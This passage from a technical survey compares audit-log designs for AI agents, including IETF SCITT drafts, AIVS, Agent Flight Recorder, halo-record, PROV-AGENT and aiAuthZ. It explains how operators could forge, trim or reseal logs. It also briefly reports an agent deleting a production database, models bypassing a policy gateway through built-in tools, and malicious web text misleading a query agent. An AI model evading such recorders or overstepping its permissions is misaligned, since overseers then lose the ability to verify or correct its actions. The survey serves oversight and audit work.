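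The best way to check that the records include every past payment is to compare them with an outside list. An auditor can ask the card company or payment processor for every charge by the agent and look for a matching record of each, using the payment numbers in the outside-reference field. If a charge has no record, the operator has omitted something. This doesn't work when an agent reads a protected file on the operator's own server, because no outside party keeps a second list.

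### Records in single file

Each chain hash depends on the one before, so the operator can't finish a record until it has signed the previous one. Emirdag presents this as a strength because cryptography then fixes the order of the records. But this is the order in which records reached the queue, which may differ from the order in which parallel actions finished.

The draft offers two ways to manage the queue. The operator can keep it, numbering and signing the records before sending them. This is fast but requires software that tracks each agent's latest hash. Alternatively, the custodian can assign the numbers, but then every record has to wait for an exchange with the custodian. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds (an invented but plausible figure), an agent could register at most 20 records a second.

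Each agent has its own chain, so different agents don't delay each other. But all running copies of a deployment share one agent ID. If a shop runs a thousand copies of one customer-service agent and all of them issue refunds, their records must pass through a single queue. Giving each copy its own ID would remove the queue, but the auditor would then have to check a thousand chains and trust the operator's list of them.

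If the custodian is unreachable for ten minutes, the oldest records in the queue appear to miss the 300-second limit, so the custodian would have to reject them. Every later record links to the rejected ones, and the draft doesn't explain how to recover.

A Merkle tree would avoid most of this, because the operator could sign records independently and the service could then arrange them, in batches if necessary. Emirdag argues that a chain hash in a receipt gives the same guarantee as a Merkle inclusion proof. This is roughly right on the day a record is registered, but to connect an old receipt to today's chain, an auditor needs the header of every record in between. With a tree, the auditor would need a few dozen hashes at most. The chain also isn't yet a registered type of log structure under the IETF's receipt format, and Emirdag leaves that step to a later version.

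### Asking the custodian for a record

Emirdag expects readers to arrive "after the fact, with zero prior context", but puts query interfaces outside the scope of the profile. For exchanges with the custodian, it relies on SCITT's own interface, SCRAPI, which Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026), in *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*, define with three basic operations:

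```
GET   /.well-known/scitt-keys    fetch the service's public keys
POST  /entries                   register a signed statement
GET   /entries/{id}              fetch the receipt for one entry
```

Only the first and third requests are for reading, and neither returns a record. To fetch a receipt, the reader must already know the entry's ID, which the service gave to whoever registered the statement. An auditor who has just heard of a suspicious payment doesn't have that ID. SCRAPI has no request that lists an agent's entries, searches them by date or fetches a consistency proof, so it offers a reader less than RFC 6962 did in 2013. If the service has no receipt for an ID, it returns an unsigned "not found" error. It returns the same kind of error when a registration has failed, so the error is weak evidence that an action went unrecorded.

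For old receipts, SCRAPI recommends that services keep their retired public keys available for as long as someone may need to verify a receipt. If a key is no longer in use, the reader can request a new receipt for the same entry, signed with a current key. Readers who expect to check a receipt years later must also store the key themselves, which is sensible since a custodian may go out of business.

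Custodians would have to build their own access controls and search tools. The Emirdag draft requires them to limit access to people with permission and a stated purpose, while SCRAPI lets each service decide whether and how to authenticate its users. A regulator dealing with five custodians could therefore have to use five different login systems and search methods.

### AIVS: one session in one file

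*AIVS*, the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard (Stone, 2026), removes the custodian. The operator exports a whole session as a compressed file, which it can email to a customer and which the recipient can check offline. The file contains the log, a short description of the session, a signature, the signer's public key and a Python script that verifies the log. It covers every action, not only the material ones. For the egg order, it would include the listings and the basket as readable text.

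The log's inputs, outputs and error messages are unprotected, though. The signature covers only the row hashes, and each hash is computed from seven other fields: the row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, time and previous hash. Someone could change "Instacart" to "Mercato" in the inputs, or replace the recipient of an email, and the script would still report that the session is "intact and unmodified". When an agent runs JavaScript, the inputs should include the code and its hash. A forger can change both together, although Stone describes them as cryptographic proof of what ran.

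Stone left these fields out so that operators could shorten long outputs and remove secrets without breaking the chain. Emirdag's method of storing a hash of the original would also have allowed this. AIVS instead replaces secrets with "REDACTED" and keeps no hash of them. It does this for any input whose name contains strings such as "key" or "token", so a search tool's `keywords` would also be redacted.

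The signature is optional, and the public key comes from the same file as the log. An operator can therefore fabricate an entire session. Stone acknowledges this, along with the lack of independent timestamps. A dishonest operator can also replace the bundled verification script with one that always reports success. Stone publishes a separate copy of the verifier for companies that forbid running outside scripts, and everyone else would be safer using it too.

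Stone's draft allows the file's hash to be registered with a SCITT service, which would fix part of this. That hash would also cover the inputs and outputs. The receipt would show that the file existed in that form when it was registered, but not that the session took place as described.

### Where the drafts stand

RFC 9943 and RFC 9942, which defines the receipt format, are Proposed Standards, the entry level of the IETF's standards track. The IETF has approved SCRAPI, which is waiting for final editing. The agent drafts have no comparable standing. An Internet-Draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF asks people to cite one only as work in progress. The IETF lists the agent profile as an individual draft, not a working group's. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, also publishes the record format that the profile uses. The profile's first version was set to expire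 on 15 October 2026. AIVS is also an individual submission, and its September version expires on 8 March 2027.

The drafts also compete. In slides that the IETF (2026) published from the SCITT group's July meeting, Steven Mih, who has written another agent draft, reported on tests among seven parties. Four codebases computed identical bytes from the same records, and two logs each issued a valid receipt for the same statement. But each draft had its own rules for turning a record into bytes before hashing it, and one log hashed the raw bytes of an identifier instead of its written form. An auditor would need a separate procedure for every format. Mih asked the group to adopt one common rule for this conversion and to leave the contents of agent records to a different group, which the IETF had yet to set up.

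## Agent Flight Recorder: opening selected records and anchoring the log outside the operator

The IETF agent profile requires every reader to trust a custodian. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a research prototype that avoids this by publishing the log's checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it. The operator keeps the log and encrypts its contents, but can open individual events to an auditor without opening the rest.

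### Eight fields for each action

Suppose that a coding agent deletes a customer's production database, as Replit's did in July 2025, and the customer wants to know how it happened. The recorder would have written one event for the deletion, with eight fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The guardrails that checked the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version |
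| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and the prompt they were shown |
| Execution | The command that ran, with its exact parameters |
| Effects | The result, error or change in state |
| Context provenance | The documents and tool outputs the agent had used, and whether it was working in development, staging or production |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, its tools and its add-ons |
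| Delegation provenance | The agent that requested the action, the authority it passed on, and the hash of the matching event in its own log |

Intent and execution are separate fields, so an investigator can tell whether the software between the model and the database changed the command. A guardrail's verdict can be "deny", so a blocked attempt gets a proper record, which it wouldn't under Emirdag's profile. The approval field includes the prompt because a person may have approved a misleading description of the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that in real use this field should carry the approver's signature on that specific action. Without that signature, the field contains only the operator's claim that the person approved the action.

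The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning by design. The researchers argue that reasoning traces vary between providers and model versions, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be off limits for customers to log under a provider's contract. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, by contrast, calls on developers to log such traces. Without these traces, the intent field would show that the agent proposed deleting the database but not why. The context field partly makes up for this. If the agent had just read a document containing malicious instructions, an investigator could find the document there.

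### From one event to a public checkpoint

The recorder splits each event into a payload and a record. The payload contains the eight fields in full, and the operator can store it encrypted. The record is short and unencrypted, and contains the event's ID and sequence number, the hash of the payload, the hash of the previous record, and a few details such as the tool's name and the time. Someone with every record but no decryption keys could see which tools the agent used and when, but not what it did with them. However, they might guess a predictable payload from its hash.

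The recorder links the records in a hash chain and groups them into epochs, of 100 events in most of the tests. At the end of epoch *t* it builds a Merkle tree over the epoch's records, with root M_t, and combines that with the result from the epoch before:

```
R_t = H( M_t, R_t-1 )
```

R_t is the epoch root, H is SHA-256, and the first epoch uses 32 zero bytes in place of an earlier result. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch root no longer fits anything before it. The software anchors each epoch by publishing R_t on the blockchain, with a hash of the previous epoch root as a back-pointer. The log's contents stay off the blockchain.

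Say that the deletion is event 1,237, in epoch 12, which covers events 1,200 to 1,299. The customer's auditor first wants to confirm that the event is in the log, without seeing its content. The operator supplies the record, the previous epoch root R_11, and the seven hashes that make up the inclusion proof for a tree of 100 records. The auditor then makes three checks:

1. Hash the record and combine the result with the seven hashes, one at a time, to get M_12.
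2. Compute H( M_12, R_11 ) and compare it with the R_12 on the blockchain.
3. Hash R_11 and compare the result with the back-pointer published with R_12, then confirm that R_11 is itself on the blockchain.

If everything matches, the auditor knows that a record of, say, a shell command at 14:03 existed in this form when the operator anchored the epoch, but doesn't yet know what the command was or whether anyone had approved it.

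To let the auditor check the content, the operator also hands over the encrypted payload and the key for that one event. The auditor decrypts the payload, hashes it, compares the result with the payload hash in record 1,237, and repeats the three checks above. The auditor can now read the approval field and be sure that nobody has filled it in since the anchor.

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the first check as proof that the record is authentic and unmodified, but it shows only that the record has not changed since it was anchored. At one event per second, an epoch takes 100 seconds to fill, and whoever controls the machine can still change the record during that time. An operator can also delay the anchor on purpose, so the researchers suggest that an outsider monitor whether anchors arrive regularly.

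### Opening three events out of a thousand

The recorder derives all its encryption keys from one master secret, using HKDF, a standard function that is easy to compute forwards and infeasible to reverse:

```
epoch key = HKDF( master secret, epoch ID )
event key = HKDF( epoch key,     event ID )
```

A thousand events fill ten epochs. If an auditor is investigating three of the events, the operator releases the keys for those three, which open only their payloads. The auditor can't derive the epoch key from an event key, and so can't compute any other event's key.

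The protection disappears if the auditor gets the epoch key, because the event IDs are in the unencrypted records and the auditor could use them with the key to compute all 100 event keys in the epoch. The master secret would open the whole log. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme suits an audit in which the operator cooperates, and that a subpoena for an epoch key would defeat it. If an order named only the three events, the operator could comply by handing over three keys, so much would depend on the court's wording.

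Relying on the operator's cooperation also gives it a lot of control over what the auditor can read. The auditor has to choose events from their tool names and times. The operator can then refuse to release a key or claim to have lost it, in which case the auditor could prove that the payload existed but not what was in it. Each event key opens all eight fields at once, so an auditor who needs only the approval may also have to see patient data in the arguments.

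*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) divides the data by field instead. For example, a company may want to know whether its agent emails outsiders. The checking system needs the domain of the recipient's address, but not the name before the @ sign or the body of the email. The agent's software therefore sends only the domain and a hash of the full parameters, which it computes before removing anything. The company can later change which fields it shares, and the old entries will still verify. An auditor who obtains the original email can check it against the hash.

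Oswal objects to encrypted payloads because the party under audit usually holds the key. This matters less for the flight recorder, whose operator produced the payload and could read it anyway. Oswal's own design requires trust in the agent's software, because the checking system never sees the full parameters. If the software submits a false hash, the log will commit to parameters the agent didn't use.

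### What the evaluation measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of the recorder, each adding one layer to the one before. Their test program generated up to 10,000 artificial tool calls of eight kinds, including file edits, database queries, approvals and delegations. To measure timings, they ran each version 30 times on one Apple computer.

| Version | Layer added | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
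|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schema | Eight fields in a binary format | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain | Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle | Merkle tree for each epoch | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Full | Anchoring on a blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log. The paper describes the totals as what the system "adds". Roughly one event in 100 also has to wait about 30 milliseconds while the software closes the epoch and signs the anchor. Neither delay matters much next to a typical tool call. The researchers repeated the timing on 38 events from five real runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, and the full system added about 14 microseconds. None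 of the five versions includes encryption, so the figures leave out the overhead of selective disclosure.

The researchers estimated that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30. They measured the computation used by 100 anchors on a test version of Base, a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, then assumed a fee for each unit of computation and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency. If the fee were ten times higher, the cost would still be only $23. Anchoring directly on Ethereum would cost $6,885 under their assumptions. Shorter epochs cost more but leave less time for tampering. With ten events per epoch, the cost on Base rises to $22.95 and the gap between anchors falls from 100 seconds to ten.

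The 90% in the table understates how much of the log the hash chain protects. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, one of which was the last event. A hash chain can't protect the last event, because no later record contains its hash. It protects the other 9,999 events as long as the attacker doesn't recompute the chain.

A fork is a split view in which two versions of the log share the same beginning and then differ, and only an outside checkpoint exposes it. "Agent Flight Recorder" tested this by anchoring one version, recording another, and checking the second version's epoch roots against the anchors. The mismatch exposed the fork 100% of the time. That was bound to happen because different records almost certainly give different hashes, so the test mostly shows that the code works.

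The Agent Flight Recorder paper also tests how well searches find failures planted in artificial logs. A text search for the guardrail checks relevant to one incident returned 79 matches, of which one was correct (a precision of 0.013). A text search for the relevant delegation returned 13 matches, of which one was correct (0.077). Searching the structured fields gave a precision of 1.0 for both. The Schema version, which has no hash chain, tree or anchor, did just as well, so the improvement came from organising the log better, and an operator could get it without cryptography.

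The artificial logs can't show whether the recorder would help in a real investigation. The researchers planted the failures, wrote the queries and knew the right answers, whereas a real investigator may not know which field to search. The SWE-agent runs contained no approvals or delegations, the events people are most likely to dispute. More importantly, the program that generated the events sent all of them to the recorder. In a real deployment an action can bypass the recorder and leave no trace, and the paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The researchers suggest running the recorder on hardware that proves which software it is running, so that an operator couldn't quietly disable it, but they haven't built this.

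*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes another system, which seals the record of a whole agent run, and its test results give some idea of how much a recorder can miss. In ten test scenarios, the system captured every expected model call and every call through a widely used tool protocol. But it scored only 0.652 for completeness against all the evidence the scenarios should have produced, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event.

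### How an operator can trim and reseal its own log

Halo-record, a small open-source package by Brian Kuan, writes a hash-chained log of an agent's actions that a software vendor can give to its customers. According to PyPI's *halo-record*, anyone can verify the log without a secret. Anyone can also rebuild it without one, because each record's hash depends only on its contents and the previous record's hash.

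Suppose a vendor's log has 500 records, and the vendor wants to hide records 201 to 340. It deletes them, puts the hash of record 200 into record 341, and recomputes every hash from there to the end. The new log has 360 records and passes verification. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for agents that design genomes, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a vendor can delete records from the end of the log without recomputing anything.

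A vendor that holds the chain can hide an edit by resealing it, just as it can hide a deletion. Kuan's documentation warns about deleted days but says that a chain held by the vendor still proves that nobody edited or reordered the records. Under brian_kuan's launch post in *Show HN*, a reader asked why someone who could delete a record and reseal the chain couldn't also edit one.

Kuan's remedy is a witness that periodically stores the record count and the latest hash. If a witness had stored both for the 500-record log on Wednesday night, the shorter log would match neither. Kuan presents this as a check on completeness, but Zhao proves that it can't reveal an action the operator never recorded.

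Kuan plans to fund the project by hosting a witness. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* quotes him saying that vendors volunteer for the logs "because it closes deals". In the discussion of his launch post, another reader said that no big name was hosting a witness, and Kuan agreed that this was a problem. But a customer can store two numbers without anyone's help. If the vendor signs them, the customer can later show them to anyone as evidence against the vendor.

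### Who should hold the checkpoint

| Holder | What a reader learns from the checkpoint | Whom the reader must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the operator says now | The operator | It can replace the log and the checkpoint together |
| Timestamping authority | The checkpoint existed by a certain time | The authority | It doesn't compare the checkpoint with earlier ones |
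| Transparency log | The checkpoint existed and is on a lasting list | The log's operator | It can show split views unless witnesses countersign |
| Hosted witness | The log has only grown, if the witness checks this | The witness | It may depend on the operator's fees |
| Public blockchain | The checkpoint existed by a certain time, and anyone can look it up | The network as a whole | The reader must know which account belongs to the operator |

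Timestamping is the oldest of the options for anchoring a log outside the operator. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) defines a timestamping authority as a trusted third party that issues signed tokens showing that some data existed at a particular time. The authority must use a trustworthy clock and timestamp only a hash of the data, so it doesn't see the data itself.

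*Mandato* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against signed mandates. According to the paper, timestamps from a qualified provider give checkpoints a legal presumption of integrity under eIDAS, the EU's rules on electronic identification and trust services. A blockchain entry isn't automatically backed by an institution that a judge already recognises.

But a timestamping authority doesn't keep track of what it has stamped. An operator could prepare an honest log and a cleaned-up one, have both timestamped on the same evening, and decide later which to show. The authority returns both tokens to the operator, which can discard the one for the log it doesn't show.

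*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), another individual IETF draft, requires witnesses to follow the rule used for certificate logs and countersign a checkpoint only if it extends the last one they accepted. If the check fails, the witness must refuse and treat the failure as evidence of tampering. Halo-record's count and hash aren't enough for this check, because a witness that holds only those two numbers can't tell whether the next pair comes from the same log.

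Mih also requires operators that publish checkpoints to declare how often they will do so, which makes a missing checkpoint easy to notice. A witness that the operator runs doesn't count. Mih concedes that even with honest witnesses, the operator may be keeping a second, undisclosed log.

An operator can combine these methods. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's software signs each sealed record, gets a timestamp for it, adds it to a Merkle log and has outside witnesses countersign the log's checkpoints. This provides most of what the flight recorder gets from a blockchain, though no independent verifier has yet tried the evidence files the software exports.

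### When a public blockchain is worth using

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain only for disputes in which the parties never agreed on an intermediary. In their example, one organisation's agent delegates a task to another organisation's agent, the task causes harm, and neither side trusts the other's log. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough. They also concede that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for two parties that have already agreed on an auditor.

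The example doesn't support the argument very well. Organisations whose agents exchange tasks must already have agreed on how the agents identify themselves and prove their authority, and they could have named a timestamping authority at the same time. They could also do without an intermediary by sending each other signed checkpoints every hour.

The researchers acknowledge that a blockchain also needs some arrangements in advance. The auditor has to know which account and program on the blockchain belong to the operator, and the researchers expect the operator to publish this in a signed document. The blockchain stores only hashes, so the auditor still has to get the payload, inclusion proof and key from the operator or from a store the parties agreed on.

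The case for public anchors is stronger in disputes between strangers. If an agent harms someone who had no contract with its operator, the victim won't have collected any checkpoints. The victim's lawyer could still find public anchors, and the operator couldn't withdraw them, whereas it could discard a timestamp. A public transparency log with several independent witnesses would work nearly as well if the court accepted the witnesses. The evaluation doesn't help to choose between the two because it didn't include timestamps, signed checkpoints or a transparency log. Only the full version of Agent Flight Recorder let a neutral outsider verify the disputed record, but the other four versions had no outside checkpoint at all.

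Using a blockchain doesn't always remove dependence on an intermediary either. *snaproot* (2026) points out that OriginStamp, a timestamping service its creators call decentralised, collects its customers' hashes on a central server before anchoring them to Bitcoin. Many of the cheaper networks that make the $2.30 figure possible rely on a single computer to put transactions in order. Users can bypass it by going through Ethereum directly, so a failure would delay new anchors but leave old ones intact.

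Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, also proposes anchoring agents' records on a blockchain, but accepts that timestamps or transparency logs could do the same job if everyone is clear about whom they are trusting. Brömme is more concerned that compromised logging software could replace a real message between two agents with a harmless one before the record is anchored. Any of the five holders would accept the resulting checkpoint.

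## Querying the records of a running agent: PROV-AGENT and aiAuthZ

An auditor watching a running agent usually starts from something that looks wrong and has to find its cause before the agent repeats it. A hash chain is little help because it links each record to the one written just before it, which may have nothing to do with the cause.

### How PROV-AGENT traces a bad decision

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general model called PROV for recording causes. An *entity* is a piece of data, an *activity* is a process that uses or produces data, and an *agent* is a person or program responsible for an activity. Named relations connect them. For example, an activity `used` an entity, and an entity `wasGeneratedBy` an activity. The relations form a graph that a reader can follow backwards from any result.

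Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend this model to AI agents:

| PROV class | What PROV-AGENT adds |
|---|---|
| Agent | The AI agent |
| Activity | Each tool call and each call to a model |
| Entity | Each prompt and response, and the model with its settings |

A tool call `wasInformedBy` a model call, which `used` a prompt and generated a response. The same graph includes ordinary computing tasks and their data, so a reader can trace how the agent's work connects to the rest of the workflow. To record this, a programmer adds one line above each tool's code and wraps the model. The software then streams the records to a database while the agent runs. The first version records only the agent's ID and name, though the data model can also hold the versions of its tools.

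The researchers' example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next one, and another program scores the predictions. An agent then asks GPT-4o to choose a setting. Each choice affects the next, so one error can spread through the whole part.

Suppose that the decision for layer 2 looks wrong. An investigator could trace it like this:

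1. Follow `wasGeneratedBy` from the decision to the tool call that produced it.
2. Follow `wasInformedBy` from the tool call to the model call.
3. Read the prompt and the response. If the prompt contained good scores and the response picked a poor option, the fault probably lies with the model.
4. If the scores look wrong, go back through the scoring program and the physics model to the sensor data for layer 2. Check the decision for layer 1 as well, since the tool call also used that.
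5. Follow the links forward from the decision to find the later layers it affected.

The graph shows what data the agent had when it made a decision, but the `used` relation doesn't mean that an input changed that decision. Souza and colleagues also treat the model's response as the reasoning behind the decision, although a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer.

PROV-AGENT tests its queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. It reports no accuracy or timing figures, so the evaluation shows only that the graph can answer such questions. It also describes no hashes, signatures or checkpoints. Scientists debugging their own experiment can reasonably do without these, but an outsider would have to trust whoever runs the database.

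### Questions in plain English

Few auditors will want to write graph queries. In a follow-up, *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) built a second agent that answers plain-English questions about a run in progress. Its language model receives a summary of the records (field names, data types and a few example values), so the prompt stays short however large the log becomes. The model writes a query, which ordinary software runs on recent records held in memory.

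The team wrote 20 test questions with a correct query for each, and had GPT and Claude models grade the generated queries from 0 to 1. With only a basic description of the task, GPT-4 averaged 0.06. Adding a few worked examples and some written guidelines raised the average to 0.92, and the full set of aids raised it to 0.97. Those grades came from GPT, while Claude gave GPT's queries 0.91.

A scientist then asked ten questions during a chemistry run on the Frontier supercomputer, and two of the answers were wrong. The agent said the original molecule, ethanol, had 81 atoms instead of nine, because it had also counted the atoms in every fragment. It also gave one correct energy value in the wrong unit. A chemist would notice that ethanol doesn't have 81 atoms, but an auditor who asks how many payments an agent made may not know what number to expect. The interface shows the code behind each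 answer, which helps readers who understand code. An audit should be based on that code and the records it returned, and use the plain-English answer only as a guide.

The tests also left out the questions that matter most here, those that trace causes through many steps in the stored database, as the printer example requires. They covered recent records in memory, and Souza and colleagues expect such tracing to need significant further work.

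### The audit endpoints of aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* records much less about causes but keeps a hash chain that readers can check. Its gateway, which runs on a separate machine and decides whether to allow tool calls, adds a row to the chain for every decision and every authentication attempt. Other programs can access the audit by sending requests to two addresses, called endpoints.

One endpoint recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break and its type. An operator can use it to find a damaged row. An outside auditor who calls it learns only that the operator's own gateway reports the chain as intact, so the auditor should export the rows and repeat the calculation independently.

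The other endpoint returns the latest hash so it can be stored somewhere the operator can't overwrite it, such as a transparency log or a cloud folder locked against changes. The paper leaves this step to the operator, but an auditor with access to the endpoint could do it just as well by requesting the hash every hour and saving each one as a checkpoint.

Even an intact chain may not show who authorised an action. Users' messages to the gateway carry an HMAC, a tag computed from the message and a secret key that the user and the gateway share, so the gateway could produce a valid tag itself. If OpenAI had used this system for the egg order and the log contained an approval from Fowler, the tag would prove nothing to someone who suspected OpenAI of inventing the approval. The paper acknowledges this and suggests signatures with a private key for each user, which would require managing those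 keys and add some delay.

By default the gateway only allows or denies a call and leaves other software to carry it out, so a row marked "allow" doesn't establish that the action took place. An action can also happen without being recorded. In tests with two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools and never called the gateway.

### Erasing records without breaking the chain

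Operators sometimes have to delete personal data from a log, but deleting a row would break the hash chain. aiAuthZ avoids this by hashing the decision and a digest of each message instead of the stored message. When a row passes its retention date, the software clears the encrypted contents and marks the row as redacted, but leaves the hashed values unchanged so that the chain still verifies. It then adds a row recording the erasure.

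An auditor can still see that the gateway allowed an email at 14:03, but would need the recipient's copy to read it. The auditor could check that copy against the digest, and could also use the row that records the erasure to see whether an operator began clearing records just after an investigation opened.

Even after the erasure, someone could still guess short, predictable messages from their digests, and clearing a database doesn't clear its backups. If the operator encrypted each record under an independent random key, destroying the key would make every copy of that record unreadable. The per-event keys in Agent Flight Recorder wouldn't work for this, because the operator can always rederive them from the master secret.

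### What a read-only interface needs

Neither system was designed as an interface for outside auditors, but their gaps suggest what one would need.

Each reader needs a separate account with no administrative powers. In aiAuthZ, the administrators who export audit records also issue access tokens and set policy. An outside auditor in that role could change the rules being audited, or be accused of changing them.

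The auditor's account should cover only certain agents, dates and fields, and it should expire. These limits can interfere with tracing causes, since the path back from a suspicious email may lead into another customer's session. An interface could return just the type and hash of an out-of-scope record, so the auditor would know it exists and could ask for permission to open it.

The software that answers queries should have no credentials for writing to the log. The query agent from Oak Ridge wouldn't meet this condition, because it runs model-written code on the records in memory and publishes warnings about unusual values to the same stream that carries the records. An agent's records can also include text from web pages, so a malicious instruction in one of the summary's example values could mislead the model that answers the auditor's questions. It would be safer to run queries on a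 copy of the log, through a read-only database account.

The operator should log every read so that users can find out who opened their private data. The Oak Ridge system partly does this by recording the query agent's tool calls and model calls as activities, with the prompts and responses attached as data. But the operator can also use a log of reads to infer what an investigator suspects. To prevent this, an independent party could hold the text of the queries until the investigation ends, while the operator sees only the number of queries and their hashes.

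Finally, each answer should name the checkpoint it was computed from, because a running agent keeps adding records. "No approval found" means little without that limit, but an auditor can later test the claim "no approval among the first 4,120 records". Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a Merkle tree log that signs a new checkpoint after every event, so a live reader doesn't have to wait for a batch to fill. Their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core and spent 83% of its time on signatures. Their *Super-Efficient Aggregating History-Independent Persistent Authenticated Dictionaries* describes dictionaries that give verifiable answers about past versions of their data. An auditor could use one to check what permissions an agent held when it took an action.

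### Why genuine records can make an incomplete answer

Suppose an auditor asks for every email an agent sent outside the company today. The log contains five, but the operator returns three, each with a valid inclusion proof. The auditor can't detect the omission from these proofs, because each one connects a single record to the root, and the other hashes in it could cover anything, including the two missing emails. A consistency proof would also pass, because the operator left those emails out of the answer but didn't remove them from the log.

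The simplest remedy is for the auditor to download the whole log, as monitors do with certificates, and search the copy. After checking the copy against a checkpoint, the auditor can run any query without revealing it to the operator. Stone's proposed export file allows the same kind of search within one agent session. But a full download gives the auditor everyone's private records unless the operator has encrypted them, and then the auditor can search only the unencrypted fields.

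Crosby and Wallach offer a way to prove that a partial answer is complete. They attach a label to every record and combine the labels on the way up the tree. For a log of payments, the label could be the amount spent, and each branch could carry the highest amount anywhere below it. Here is the eight-entry egg-order log with such labels in brackets:

```
                   root [31.43]
                /                \
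          H1-4 [0]            H5-8 [31.43]
                              /          \
                        H5-6 [0]      H7-8 [31.43]

/        \
                                H7 [31.43]     H8 [0]
```

Each hash now covers the labels below it as well as the hashes, and the checkpoint covers the root and its label. An auditor asks for every entry with spending over $10. The operator returns entry 7 with H8, H5-6 and H1-4, the same three hashes as in an ordinary inclusion proof, with their labels added. The auditor recomputes the checkpoint and sees that all three closed branches have a maximum of zero, so none should contain another match. If the operator tried to hide entry 7 by sending H7-8 as a closed branch, the auditor would see from its label, 31.43, that the branch contained a match.

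The size of the answer depends mainly on the number of matches. In a log of a million records, each match adds at most about 20 levels of hashes and labels. The prototype used 20 bytes of labels at every node in the tree, as much space as the hash itself.

The operator also has to choose the labels when it sets up the log. If it labels only amounts, nobody can later get a complete list of emails by recipient without opening the whole log. Crosby and Wallach suggest summarizing keywords in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that can produce false matches but never misses a word that is present. False matches make the answer longer, but the auditor can discard them.

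Crosby and Wallach distrust the party that keeps the log but trust the clients that send it events to label them correctly. This assumption is the method's main weakness for agents, because an agent's operator usually controls both the harness and the log. The operator could label the egg order as costing nothing or put a false maximum on a branch. An auditor would discover either false entry only by opening the affected part of the tree, so audits also need random checks of records outside the answer.

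With the same labels, an operator can delete the records that a retention rule allows it to delete, keep the hashes and labels of the deleted branches, and prove that it deleted nothing else. In a test on four million server log entries, Crosby and Wallach kept only those from one computer, which removed 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree.

An alternative is a dictionary that returns everything stored under a key, such as an agent's ID, with a proof that the list is complete. In earlier designs, either that proof or the proof that records had only been added to the log grew in proportion to the log. Tomescu and co-authors found a design that keeps both proofs short, but adding records is slow and takes a lot of memory, and they don't yet consider it practical to deploy.

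### How an honest log loses records

No query can return a record that never reached the log, and an operator can lose records without meaning to. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this in a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. The system appends each decision, execution and receipt to a ledger, a text file with one record per line. When the tests ran one at a time, the ledger captured every stage of every action. When several processes wrote to it at once, records disappeared:

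| Processes writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The tests also left 12 damaged lines in the ledger. The reading software skipped such lines without warning, so someone reading it would have had no reason to suspect missing records. Jing fixed the losses by letting only one process write at a time and forcing each record onto the disk before continuing. After that, the system lost nothing with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

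With two writers and no lock, about one record in ten vanished, so an auditor who found no approval couldn't safely conclude that nobody had given one. An operator who had skipped the approval could also blame the missing record on the ledger. Numbering the events before they enter the queue would expose such losses. Jing separately recommends a regular check that counts the damaged lines.

Reading slowed as the ledger grew. At 50,000 lines, looking up the newest record took 163.83 milliseconds and the oldest 676. Jing expects a system that makes a few hundred decisions a day to reach that size within a month or two. The software had been scanning the whole file, so Jing changed it to read backwards from the end and stop at the first match. Finding the newest record then took 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest still took 228 because, without an index, the search had to pass through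 every later record.

In a 24-hour test before the change, the delay grew by 50 milliseconds for every 10,000 lines. In a similar test after the change, it still grew by 25 milliseconds, but much of that apparently came from the test program, which was reading the entire ledger to find single records. With the test program corrected, the growth fell to 4.6 milliseconds per 10,000 lines. All these measurements come from one Windows computer, so results on other systems will differ.

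Delays of this size would hardly bother a human auditor, but they matter more to the agent, because the system checks the same ledger before it lets an action run. Jing warns that an attacker could slow the system by repeatedly looking up very old records. An auditor investigating last year's actions would make many such lookups, which is another reason to give auditors a separate copy of the log.

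## The Hearsay experiments: can an outsider tell whether a record is true?

Jing could count the records the ledger lost because the tests produced a known number. An outsider with a finished log doesn't have that number, and a log that looks complete may still omit actions or describe ones that never happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often readers notice these problems. Their benchmark is named after the legal rule that a party can't establish a fact by quoting its own out-of-court statement.

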